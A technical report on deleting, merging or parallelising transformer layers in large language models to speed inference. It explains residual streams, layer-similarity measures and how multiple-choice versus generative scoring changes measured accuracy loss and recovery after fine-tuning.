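# Removing Transformer Layers to Cut Inference Cost: Accuracy Loss and Recovery by Brief Fine-Tuning

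## Layers, effective depth and how accuracy is scored

A large language model (LLM) predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. To make each prediction, it passes numbers through a stack of near-identical blocks called layers, each of which processes the output of the one below it. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, has 32 layers. Running the whole stack takes time and electricity for every token, so engineers have tried to shorten it after training by deleting layers, merging them, or running some in parallel. The shortened model is faster but usually less accurate, and a short extra training run recovers part of the lost accuracy. The size of the loss and the recovery depends on the model, the method and, to a surprising degree, how accuracy is measured.

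Earlier findings offer some encouragement for removing layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that earlier studies agree that LLMs use their depth inefficiently, with many layers that are redundant or make only small updates. Nearly all the experiments use models with roughly 2 to 70 billion parameters that are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters. Outsiders cannot remove layers from the strongest commercial models, so direct evidence about those is scarce.

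### What a layer does

A decoder layer has two parts. The attention part gathers information from earlier tokens in the text, and the feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. Each part rescales its input to a standard size, computes something from it, and adds the result to the vector it started from. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write this out in four lines, with x for the vector that enters the layer:

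a = Attention(Norm(x))
x′ = x + a
m = FeedForward(Norm(x′))
output = x′ + m

Substituting the second line into the fourth gives output = x + (a + m). If f stands for everything a layer computes, the whole layer reduces to

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

where l is the layer's number. The running vector x is the residual stream. It begins as a numerical code for the token, every layer adds its contribution, and after the last layer the model converts the total into a probability for each possible next token.

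The addition makes it mechanically possible to remove layers. Every layer reads and writes a vector of the same length, so layer 15 can accept the output of layer 10 without an adapter, though it may not compute anything useful from it.

The same equation also explains why inference is slow. Layer 11 needs x(11), which is not available until layer 10 has finished. In ordinary decoding the model also needs each token before it can start on the next, so a 32-layer model takes 16,000 layer steps in sequence to generate a 500-token answer. Extra hardware can make each step faster or serve more users at once, but it does not reduce the number of sequential steps.

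### Three ways to shorten the stack

In the intact model, two neighbouring layers f and g turn an input x into x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)), because g's input includes what f has added.

Dropping, which many papers call layer pruning, deletes whole layers. Without g, the pair produces x + f(x), which goes straight into the next remaining layer. Experimenters usually drop the layers that change their input least, using a measure such as Block Influence (one minus the average cosine similarity between a layer's input and output).

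Merging replaces f and g with one new layer, in the hope of keeping something of both. The new layer's weights are computed from theirs, for example by averaging. Merging saves as much time and memory as dropping one of the two.

Layer Parallelism keeps both layers, f and g, but runs them at the same time on the same input x and adds their outputs to it, giving x + f(x) + g(x). The only change is that g's input no longer includes f's output. *Leveraging the True Depth of LLMs* (González, Paliotta and colleagues, 2026) introduced this pairing as a change to a trained model that needs no retraining. The model keeps all its weights, so it needs as much memory and arithmetic as before, and it runs faster only if the hardware has the capacity to compute both layers at once.

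All three methods can be compared by effective depth, the number of layer steps that must run one after another from input to output. If 14 layers of a 32-layer model are paired, they form 7 steps, and the other 18 layers are unchanged, so the effective depth is 7 + 18 = 25. Dropping 7 layers or merging 14 layers two by two also gives 25. If every step took equal time and nothing else slowed the machine, each of these models would run about 32/25, or 1.28, times as fast as the original. Equal effective depth does not imply equal accuracy, since the paired model still holds all 32 layers' weights and the dropped one holds only 25.

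### Effective depth is not layer utilisation

Some papers instead use "effective depth" for the number of layers in an intact model that do substantial new computation. Layer utilisation is a better name for that quantity. It can differ widely from effective depth as used in this report, even for the same model.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, used three rules to measure utilisation in the Qwen2.5 family of open models. The first finds the layer where contributions switch from cancelling what is already in the residual stream to reinforcing it. The other two decode the stream at each layer, as though the model ended there, and compare that prediction with the final one. The second rule finds the layer where the gap between the two distributions falls below half its maximum, and the third finds the layer where the overlap between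 their sets of five most likely tokens first passes 0.3. For the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school math problems, the three rules gave 20, 25 and 26. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) applies the 0.3 rule under another name, the "effective layer".

As far as speed is concerned, the effective depth of that Qwen model is 28 under any of the rules, because all 28 layers still run in sequence until some are removed. A low utilisation figure is a reason to try removing layers, but it does not guarantee what the shortened model will still be able to do. Hu and colleagues also concede that their measures, especially the two based on early decoding, are somewhat unstable.

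### Scoring by likelihood and scoring by written answer

The tests in this field come in two kinds. In a multiple-choice benchmark the model usually writes nothing. The software feeds it the question followed by each listed option in turn, reads off the probability the model assigns to that option, and counts the question as correct if the right option comes out highest. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) gives the rule in its common form. The score of an option c is the sum, over its tokens, of the log-probability of each token given the question and the tokens before it:

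S(c) = Σ log P(c_t | question, earlier tokens of c)

The sum is biased against long options. An option of three tokens, each with probability 0.6, has a total probability of 0.216 and loses to a one-token option with probability 0.3. The lm-evaluation-harness, which many of these studies use, therefore offers both plain accuracy and a version that normalises each option's score by its length in bytes. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, found no significant difference between the two where the answers had comparable lengths. The choice can matter when options are full sentences, which is one reason to be cautious about comparing absolute scores across papers.

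The multiple-choice tests that recur most often are these:

- MMLU, four-option exam questions across 57 subjects from law to physics;
- ARC, grade-school science questions in an Easy and a Challenge set;
- HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

In a generative benchmark the model must produce the answer itself, token by token, and a script checks the final result. Three of these matter here, all of them math:

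- GSM8K, grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic;
- MATH500, 500 problems from a larger collection of competition questions;
- AIME, an American high-school contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

Writing an answer is harder than recognising one, partly because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a ten-step solution correctly about 90% of the time; at 95% per step, it does so only about 60% of the time. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) shows the gap between recognising and writing in a model with no layers removed. On simple sums with single-digit numbers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 96% when the test was whether the correct digit was the likeliest next token, but 80% when it wrote a free-form answer that was then parsed.

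Compression widens this gap between picking the right answer from a list and writing it. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the same questions in both formats, before and after deleting half its individual weights while leaving every layer in place. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model wrote "Around 1427", which is the reference answer. The compressed model wrote "the 15th century", although it still picked 1427 from a list and the first token of the correct answer had only slipped to third place in its ranking. Among questions the intact model had answered correctly in both formats, the compressed model could pick the answer but no longer write it in 12% of cases in English and 39% in Swahili. Because the method removed no layers, these percentages don't carry over to shortened models, but the warning about multiple-choice scoring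 does.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers at each position in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the results on MMLU in three ways: by the likelihood of each option, by the likelihood of the continuation, and by the answer the model wrote out. Under both likelihood methods, accuracy fell mainly when the earliest layers were removed, and the rest looked dispensable. When the models had to write their answers, accuracy also dropped substantially after removals from the middle and deeper layers. All three methods used the same questions, so the difference cannot come from math being harder than general knowledge.

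Likelihood scoring is still appropriate for some tasks. If a model is used to sort support tickets into four categories, its user can compare the four probabilities directly, so multiple-choice accuracy is close to the right measure. It is less suitable for a chatbot or coding assistant, which has to generate text.

### Retention, and what guessing does to it

Models start from different scores, so most papers report retention, which is the shortened model's score divided by the original's. A model that falls from 80% to 60% has retained 75%. This ratio is misleading on multiple-choice tests because a model that has lost all its ability still scores above zero by guessing.

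Take an invented case. A model scores 65% on MMLU, and after somebody removes a third of its layers it scores 27%. Raw retention is 27/65, or 42%, which sounds like a badly damaged model with a fair amount left in it. But MMLU has four options, and picking at random gives 25%. The original stood 40 points above chance and the shortened model stands 2 points above it. Chance-corrected retention is

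(score − chance) / (original − chance) = (27 − 25) / (65 − 25) = 5%

The formula above comes from a standard adjustment for guessing. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, adjusts accuracy a to (a − c)/(1 − c), where c is one divided by the number of options, so that random guessing averages 0 and a perfect score is 1. Dividing the shortened model's adjusted score by the original's cancels the (1 − c) and gives the formula.

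The same problem appears in published results. Shrestha and colleagues list a Llama 3.1 8B that lost a quarter of its layers and was then briefly fine-tuned on a public instruction dataset. Its MMLU retention is 0.356, but its raw score is 24.2%, slightly worse than guessing, against about 68% for the original model. The corrected retention is therefore about −2%. The same shortened model has a similar GSM8K retention of 0.318, but this figure needs no such correction, because guessing almost never solves a word problem with an open answer. The model still solved 25% of the problems, compared with 79% before.

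Random guessing can produce high raw retention. WinoGrande, a test of which noun a blank refers to, has two options, and the original Llama model scores about 74% on it, so random guessing would retain 68% of the original accuracy. Across all seven multiple-choice tests in those tables, random guessing would retain about 52% on average. Any comparison of raw retention between multiple-choice and math tests therefore favours multiple choice.

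The corrected figure is unstable when the original model barely beats chance, because the denominator is then tiny. On OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, the same original Llama scores about 34%, so a one-point change in the shortened model's score moves its corrected retention by 11 points. The corrected figure is most useful on tests where the original model scores well above chance.

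### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a modest set of new examples. After an engineer removes layers, a short fine-tuning run lets the remaining layers adjust to the ones now next to them. Some papers call this healing.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that it adds alongside them. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. For a matrix that size, a typical LoRA trains two 4,096 by 16 matrices, which together contain about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the original. QLoRA works the same way but stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each. Shrestha and colleagues could run their QLoRA experiments on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory, while their full fine-tuning runs used three.

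Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Here the teacher is normally the original model and the student is a shortened copy of it. The student can be trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token or, more simply, trained on text the teacher generated. Shrestha and colleagues used the simpler method. They replaced the reference answers in a public dataset with the intact model's responses to the same prompts, then fine-tuned the shortened model on those responses.

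"Brief" fine-tuning covers a wide range of training budgets in this literature, which matters when comparing results. The main runs by Shrestha and colleagues used roughly 50,000 prompts twice or 90,000 once. Minitron, a publicly released version of Llama 3.1 8B with half its layers removed, was distilled on about 94 billion tokens.

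## Measurements on intact models: why some layers look removable

To decide which layers to cut, engineers usually start by running ordinary text through the intact model, recording the residual stream at every layer, and comparing each layer's input with its output. Each layer only adds to the stream, so a layer whose input and output are nearly the same is a candidate for removal.

### The residual-sum argument

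Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, set the argument out in steps. They apply the layer equation from the bottom of an L-layer model to the top, with a separate f for each layer because every layer has its own weights. This gives

x(L) = x(0) + f_0(x(0)) + f_1(x(1)) + … + f_(L−1)(x(L−1))

The final vector is therefore the token's starting code, x(0), plus one contribution from each layer. If each contribution depended only on x(0), deleting one layer of an 80-layer model would remove one contribution and leave the other 79 unchanged.

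In a real model the terms depend on each other, because each layer's input is the sum of everything below it. If someone deletes layer 30, layer 31 receives x(30) instead of x(31). This changes layer 31's contribution, and so the input of every layer above it. Gromov and colleagues expect such a mismatch to be very damaging in general.

Removing a layer does little damage if the residual stream x(l) changes slowly after the first several layers, so that x(l+1) ≈ x(l), because the next layer then receives nearly the input it was trained on. Similarly, a block of n consecutive layers can be removed with little damage if x(l+n) ≈ x(l). Depth should matter too, since an error at layer 5 of an 80-layer model passes through about 75 more layers, while an error at layer 70 passes through about ten.

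*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* describes two ways a deep model could work. In one, the layers take small steps along a smooth path. In the other, which the paper calls ensemble averaging, the layers' contributions combine like many noisy estimates of the same quantity. Either way, a model with many layers can lose one with only a modest drop in accuracy.

### Two ways to measure how much a layer changes

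Gromov and colleagues measure the change by the angle between two vectors. For the stream at layer l and the stream n layers later, the angular distance is

d = (1/π) · arccos( x(l) · x(l+n) / (|x(l)| |x(l+n)|) )

The fraction inside is the cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. A distance of 0 means the vectors point the same way, 0.5 means they are at right angles and 1 means they point in opposite directions. The team measures the distance at the last token of each text, because only that token's vector depends on the whole sequence, and averages the results over many texts.

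Real stream vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose a layer's input is (3, 4) and its output is (4, 3). The dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Its arccosine is 0.284 radians, about 16 degrees, and dividing by π gives d = 0.09.

*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Block Influence (BI), which uses the same cosine without converting it to an angle and averages it over every token. If the cosines for three tokens are 0.96, 0.99 and 0.90, the average is 0.95 and the layer's BI is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. Men and colleagues delete the layers with the lowest BI first.

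Neither score registers length. A layer that exactly doubled its input would score 0 on both.

### Deep layers resemble their neighbours

Gromov and colleagues computed angular distances on 10,000 samples of web text for seven models, ranging in size from Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, to Llama-2-70B. The smallest distances were among the deeper layers. But blocks that included the last layer had distances at or near the maximum, so the team advises never dropping it. In a few cases, such as Phi-2, the final few layers all looked important.

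The first generation of Qwen models, from Alibaba, differed from the other families in having "islands" of high similarity among the shallow layers. Gromov and colleagues think this probably explains why those models tolerated fewer deletions than the Llama-2 family. Their similarity maps rescale each row to run from 0 to 1, which makes it easy to see where the similar layers are in a model but hard to compare the amount of similarity between models.

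Men and colleagues investigated why the last layer is different by measuring Llama-2-7B's perplexity on 100 book excerpts. Removing the last layer raised perplexity from the intact model's 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only that layer's attention part barely changed it (7.65), but removing only its feed-forward part raised it to 12.35. They suggest that this feed-forward part works together with the step that converts the stream into token probabilities, so it belongs more to the model's output stage than to the stack of layers.

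### Contributions fall off halfway up

In Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2, Csordás and colleagues measured the size of each part's output relative to the stream it joins. This relative size dropped sharply about halfway up the model, and the layers after that point contributed much less. They also found that skipping a single layer in the second half had much less effect than skipping one in the first half, both on what the model computed for later tokens and on its output.

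They interpret the first half of the layers as combining information and the second half as mostly adjusting the probabilities for the next token. This fits the effect of removing late layers. The model gets steadily worse at predicting ordinary text, but its multiple-choice accuracy can hold for a while because an option that was clearly the most probable can remain so even if all the probabilities shift.

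They also tested whether a bigger model does anything new with its extra layers. For every pairing of a layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers) with a layer in Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers), they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as a quarter of the way through each model. They conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

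If that is right, the share of layers in heavy use should stay roughly constant as models grow. Hu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For the instruction-tuned models, the table shows the layer where contributions switched from cancelling what is in the residual stream to reinforcing it, with the share of the stack up to that point in brackets.

| Model | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
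|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 16 (0.61) | 20 (0.75) | 19 (0.71) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 17 (0.64) | 20 (0.75) | 18 (0.68) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 27 (0.58) | 32 (0.69) | 30 (0.65) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 43 (0.69) | 46 (0.73) | 43 (0.69) |

The share stays between 0.58 and 0.75, with no clear trend by model size. Difficulty makes little difference either. In most cases the share is slightly higher on the math tests than on HellaSwag, but it is no higher on competition problems than on school problems. Hu and colleagues also tested versions of these models that DeepSeek had trained to write out long chains of reasoning. On AIME, the reasoning version of the 7B model switched at layer 16, compared with 18 for the ordinary version, and the reasoning version of the 32B model switched at layer 46, compared with 43. They attribute the better reasoning to longer text rather than deeper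 computation per token.

The number of layers that look removable depends heavily on the rule used to find the boundary where refinement begins. For the 32B model on HellaSwag, one rule puts the boundary at layer 43, leaving about 20 layers above it. The rule that compares the model's five most likely tokens at each layer with its final five puts it at layer 61, leaving two. Some results also look like noise. For example, the rule based on the gap between probability distributions puts the 1.5B reasoning model's boundary at layer 1 on GSM8K and at layer 24 on AIME.

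Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that Llama used later layers for harder math problems or for questions needing more steps, though they tested only 20 examples per difficulty level. But *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found that on a relational reasoning task, models relied on more layers to combine information across tokens as the chain of relations got longer. The effect was strongest in models trained with fewer constraints.

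### The curse of depth

The leading explanation for why training leaves half the layers doing so little involves the rescaling step inside each layer. Nearly all current models use Pre-LN (pre-layer normalization), which rescales a layer's input before the layer computes anything but doesn't rescale the residual stream. Each layer's output therefore has a roughly fixed size, while the stream it is added to keeps growing.

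*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives how the length of the residual stream grows with depth. If each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up, so after L layers the stream's expected squared length is L and its typical length is about √L. The next layer would need an output about √L long to overwrite what is there.

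As the stream grows, a contribution of the same size produces a lower BI. After 4 layers the stream has length 2, and a new contribution of length 1 at right angles to it gives a BI of 1 − 2/√5, or 0.106. After 64 layers the stream has length 8, and the same contribution gives 1 − 8/√65, or 0.008, about one-fourteenth as much. Men and colleagues make the same argument in an appendix and note that it strictly applies only to untrained models with random weights.

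Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) gave the problem its current name in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*. They prove that the variance of the stream grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. If growth is exponential, the influence of the first layer's input on the final output stays below a fixed bound however many layers the model has, and they infer that deep layers act almost as identity maps. If growth is linear, the bound rises with depth and the inference does not follow. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives linear growth for Pre-LN models. Linear growth still supports the simpler dilution argument, because blocks near the output then add a constant amount to an ever larger stream.

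The better evidence comes from a controlled comparison in which Sun and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where the rescaling happened. In the Pre-LN model, the deep layers became similar to one another, and most layers after the first could be removed with little loss in performance. In the Post-LN model, which rescales the stream after each addition, the early layers were similar instead, and the deep layers mattered more. However, Post-LN models with 250 million parameters or more failed to train in the same experiments, with perplexity above 1,300, while Pre-LN models reached about 22 or better.

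Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, keeps Pre-LN and divides each layer's rescaled input by the square root of its layer number. In the 130-million-parameter model, this cut the variance at the last layer from about 175 to about 25 and lowered perplexity from 26.73 to 25.76. In a 1-billion-parameter model, perplexity fell from 17.02 to 15.71.

Later work gives stronger support for the claim that Pre-LN models underuse their deep layers than for LayerNorm Scaling as a fix. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) confirmed in controlled experiments that deeper Pre-LN models use their layers less well. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that LayerNorm Scaling did not discernibly improve the use of later layers, while adding layers gradually during training did. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers.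 Plain Pre-LN models kept improving up to 256 layers, far deeper than the models in this report, so extra layers can lower the training loss even when each one does little. In *DepthBench* (2026), deep layers stayed distinct with three newer designs of the residual connection (HC, mHC and AttnRes) but became more similar in the other architectures.

Researchers still disagree about how much of this redundancy comes from the architecture. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares models with a null baseline and concludes that the architecture is the cause, rather than training. Csordás and colleagues found evidence that partly conflicts with this. When they trained small models from scratch on math problems, the models used more layers for longer computations, and more still when they were trained to predict only the answers and not the questions.

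### Clustered and spread-out redundancy

Gromov's measurements suggested that similar layers sit together near the top, except for the islands in Qwen. To check whether this holds for newer models, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, ran 128 passages of web text through five models and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of layers, not only neighbours. Their Representation Locality Score is the negative base-2 logarithm of that average. A score of 1 means an average similarity of 0.5, and lower scores mean that distant layers also resemble each other.

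Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.149, which corresponds to an average similarity of 0.45. Similarity between its layers drops quickly with distance, and its redundant layers are close together. Qwen3-14B scored 0.644, which corresponds to an average similarity of 0.64, and its similar layers are scattered through the stack.

The pruning method LoRP groups layers into two, three or four clusters, depending on the score. It first removes the most redundant layer from each cluster, then keeps removing layers from whichever cluster's remaining layers are most similar. It never removes the first and last layers. When removing seven layers, it chose layers 10 and 22 to 27 in Llama 3.1 8B, and layers 3, 11, 20 and 29 to 32 in Qwen3-8B. The layers removed from Qwen3-8B are more spread out, but four of the seven are still adjacent.

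Yun and colleagues tested the shortened models on nine multiple-choice benchmarks without fine-tuning. The last column gives the best result among three existing methods, one of which ranks layers by Block Influence.

| Model | Average similarity | Layers removed | Intact | LoRP | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 7 of 32 | 67.8% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.52 | 7 of 32 | 66.2% | 60.4% | 58.7% |
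| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.53 | 11 of 40 | 69.6% | 55.1% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 7 of 36 | 68.1% | 56.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.64 | 11 of 40 | 71.2% | 52.8% | 50.5% |

LoRP scores highest in every row, mostly by a point or two, but by only a tenth of a point on Llama. A competing method did slightly better when nine layers were removed from Llama or 13 from Mistral Nemo. Llama's raw retention is 84%, but only about 67% after correction for chance, because random guessing would average about 36% on these nine tests.

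LoRP improves perplexity much more than accuracy. With seven layers removed from Qwen3-8B, perplexity was 27.9 with LoRP and 189.6 with the next best method, compared with 13.7 for the intact model, but the accuracy gain was less than one point. In another comparison, on Llama, a method that removes layers one at a time and retests after each removal had better perplexity than LoRP (18.6 against 42.0) but much worse accuracy (49.4% against 57.2%).

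Average similarity is also a poor guide to how well a model tolerates layer removal. Qwen3-8B's layers are more similar than Llama 3.1 8B's, yet it lost 11.4 points after a slightly smaller cut, compared with Llama's 10.6. OLMo 3, with mid-range similarity, lost only 5.9. Yun and colleagues say it is unclear why model families differ, and that finding out would take controlled pretraining runs.

### What a similarity score leaves out

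All these scores measure how much a layer changes the residual stream, but a very small change in the right direction can determine whether the model answers a question correctly.

Suppose a model is about to write either 7 or 8, and 8 is correct. Its stream vector has length 100, and only one direction in the stream separates the two digits. The vector leans 1 unit toward 7 until a late layer adds 2 units toward 8, so the model writes 8. The layer's Block Influence for that token is about 0.0002, which would put it near the top of any deletion list based on that score.

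*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) proves that a layer can look arbitrarily irrelevant by cosine similarity and still have a large effect on the model's performance. The paper also reports experiments that removed layers one at a time from three models and tested them on ten tasks. Cosine similarity correlated somewhat with the damage, but in many cases removing a layer it marked as irrelevant caused a large drop in performance, and removing a layer it marked as relevant sometimes caused only a small one.

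Averaging over tokens can also hide large changes to a few of them. If a layer leaves 98% of tokens almost untouched, with a cosine of 0.999, and changes the other 2% drastically, with a cosine of 0.5, its Block Influence is 0.011. A layer that changes every token slightly, with a cosine of 0.989, gets the same score. If the heavily changed tokens are the digits in a calculation, the two layers affect a math problem very differently. *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* similarly argues that cosine similarity captures geometry but misses how much information a representation carries. It instead ranks layers by entropy, which falls in the early blocks and rises through most of the later ones.

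The choice of text matters for the same reason. Gromov and colleagues and Yun and colleagues took their measurements on web pages, and Men and colleagues on books. Few tokens in such text require a chain of exact steps. LoRP picked the same layers on web pages and Wikipedia articles, which shows that the choice is stable across general prose but gives little evidence about arithmetic. Yun and colleagues did not test their shortened models on GSM8K or MATH. Gromov and colleagues tested Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, and its scores started to fall as soon as they removed any layers.

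## Dropping layers and testing multiple-choice accuracy

Researchers use similarity scores to pick layers to try deleting, then test the shortened model to check those choices. Most studies run a depth sweep, removing a few layers at a time and scoring the model after each removal. On multiple-choice tests, accuracy often stays level through many removals and then drops sharply.

### MMLU holds, then falls to chance

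The best-known sweeps come from Gromov and colleagues, who published them at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They used the same seven models as in their similarity measurements, which have 32 to 80 layers. For each number n, they found the block of n consecutive layers whose input and output had the smallest angular distance, deleted it and connected the layers on either side. They tested every shortened model before and after healing it with QLoRA on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, which can be done on one 40 GB GPU.

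The MMLU prompts included five solved questions as examples. Scores stayed nearly flat as the number of removed layers grew, then fell sharply to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The Qwen models fell first, with about 20% of their layers gone, followed by Phi-2 at 25%, Mistral 7B at 35% (about 11 of its 32 layers) and the Llama-2 family at 45–55%. Llama-2-70B fell between 40% and 50%, so it could lose about 32 of its 80 layers with little effect on its score. Scores on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about a passage, followed the same pattern. Healing kept scores slightly higher and let the models lose slightly more layers before the sharp drop, but did not prevent it.

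Larger and deeper models generally tolerated more layer removal. Gromov and colleagues suggest that small models may have been trained on so much data for their size that few of their parameters are redundant, or that deep models may have more layers to spare. Their sweeps cannot separate these explanations because size and depth increase together in the Llama-2 family.

They also tried a simpler rule, which was to delete the deepest layers except the last and then heal. Before healing, accuracy on Llama-2-70B fell quickly toward chance as more layers were removed. After healing, the rule nearly matched similarity-based selection and may have allowed slightly more layers to be removed before accuracy collapsed. Healing apparently repairs the mismatch between layers that were not originally adjacent, which matters more when the mismatch is large.

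### Why the loss curve has no cliff

The team also measured next-token loss, the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that comes next. They divided it by the loss of a model that guesses uniformly over its vocabulary, so that models with different vocabularies could be compared on one scale. Without healing, the loss rose sharply at about the same point as MMLU accuracy collapsed. With healing, it rose slowly and roughly linearly, even across the range where MMLU accuracy fell to chance. For Llama-2-70B, the slow rise continued up to at least 80% of layers removed.

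Part of the difference arises because loss changes a little whenever a probability changes a little, while accuracy on a question changes only when a wrong option overtakes the right one. Suppose the model is choosing between two letters, the correct one leads by 2.0 on the model's internal log scale, and each deleted layer reduces that lead by 0.1. The table below follows this invented example.

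| Layers deleted | Lead | Probability of the correct letter | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 | right |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 | right |
| 19 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.64 | right |
| 21 | −0.1 | 0.48 | 0.74 | wrong |

The loss does not change sharply between 19 and 21 layers, but the answer flips. If most questions have leads of similar size, their answers flip at around the same depth and benchmark accuracy drops suddenly. If the leads vary widely, accuracy declines gradually.

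That cannot be the whole explanation, because the unhealed loss jumped too. Healing repairs the damage at the collapse point for loss but not for multiple-choice accuracy, likely because of the training objective. Healing directly lowers next-token loss on web text, and the loss curve is measured on held-out text from the same collection. Web text rarely contains exam questions followed by the letter of the right answer, so a short healing run includes few examples of that task. Gromov and colleagues list the mismatch as an open question.

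On a version of MMLU in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, intact Llama-2-70B scored much lower than on the ordinary version (about 43%, against 69%). Its accuracy still stayed flat over the same stretch of layer removal, so having to write many tokens did not by itself make the model more sensitive to losing layers. Accuracy on HellaSwag, like accuracy on the math test GSM8K, began to fall as soon as any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues class HellaSwag as a reasoning test and suggest that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. A simpler explanation is that HellaSwag options are ordinary sentence endings, and the software compares their probabilities as text. The score is therefore closely related to next-token loss, which also got worse with every cut.

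### Which layers to remove

ShortGPT, the 2024 method that deletes the layers with the lowest Block Influence, became the standard baseline, and much of the later work proposed better ways to choose which layers to drop. *FinerCut*, from the same year, scored the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer separately. Averaged over nine benchmarks, Llama-3-8B kept 90% of its performance with 25% of these parts removed, and Llama-3-70B kept 95% with 30% removed, both without fine-tuning. The previous sweeps show how much a single test can differ from such an average.

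Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, compared seven selection rules under identical conditions. They removed eight of 32 layers from three models, and six from the smaller Gemma2-2B. They then ran two passes of LoRA over Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and tested without solved examples in the prompt. The rules included:

- deleting the last layers;
- deleting the layers whose removal, one at a time, raises perplexity least;
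- a Taylor rule, which uses gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if a layer's weights were zero;
- Block Influence;
- weight magnitude, which deletes the layers with the smallest weights;
- random choice.

The table gives MMLU accuracy in percent. A second variant of the magnitude rule did about as badly as the one shown.

| Rule | Vicuna-7B | Qwen1.5-7B | Gemma2-2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
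|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 48.6 | 59.7 | 56.9 | 67.9 |
| Last layers | 47.4 | 51.0 | 52.6 | 63.4 |
| Taylor | 23.2 | 52.3 | 54.3 | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | 29.4 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| Block Influence | 23.9 | 24.6 | 49.7 | 24.2 |
| Magnitude | 23.0 | 25.7 | 27.0 | 25.0 |
| Random | 23.0 | 23.7 | 34.5 | 22.8 |

Deleting the last eight layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reduced accuracy to 63.4%, about 90% of the original score after correction for guessing. Deleting the eight layers selected by Block Influence reduced it to 24.2%, no better than picking letters at random. Both pruned models have 24 layers, take the same time to run and went through the same LoRA training. Deleting the last layers was the best method or within two points of the best on all four models. Lu and colleagues report that it also performed best when they removed half the layers.

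The final version of the paper, presented at ICLR in 2026, makes the same recommendation. With a different recovery recipe, Lu and colleagues beat existing methods by 5.62 to 17.27 points on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and by 4.34 to 9.59 points on Llama-3-70B. The 17.27-point gap is the difference in average accuracy over eight tests between their recommended model and the Block Influence model. The same gap appeared in the 2024 version, which is the source of the detailed scores in the table.

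Block Influence probably did not fail because Lu and colleagues measured it on too little text. They computed it from only ten book excerpts of 128 tokens each, but when they varied the number of excerpts from one to 50, the average accuracy of the resulting Llama models stayed between 40% and 43%. The Taylor rule was much more sensitive to the number of excerpts, averaging 36% with ten or fewer and 55% with 30 or more. In the main comparison, which also used ten excerpts, the same rule scored 48%, so these experiments are noisier than the small error bars suggest.

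### The best rule depends on the test

The lead of the last-layers rule comes almost entirely from two of the eight benchmarks. For the same shortened Llama models, the accuracies in percent were:

| Test | Guessing | Intact | Last layers | Perplexity | Taylor | Block Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 33.7 | 28.6 | 24.2 |
| CMMLU (a Chinese MMLU) | 25 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 27.2 | 25.0 | 24.9 |
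| ARC-Easy | about 25 | 81.8 | 61.7 | 72.9 | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 59.1 | 40.1 | 49.3 | 49.6 | 42.0 |
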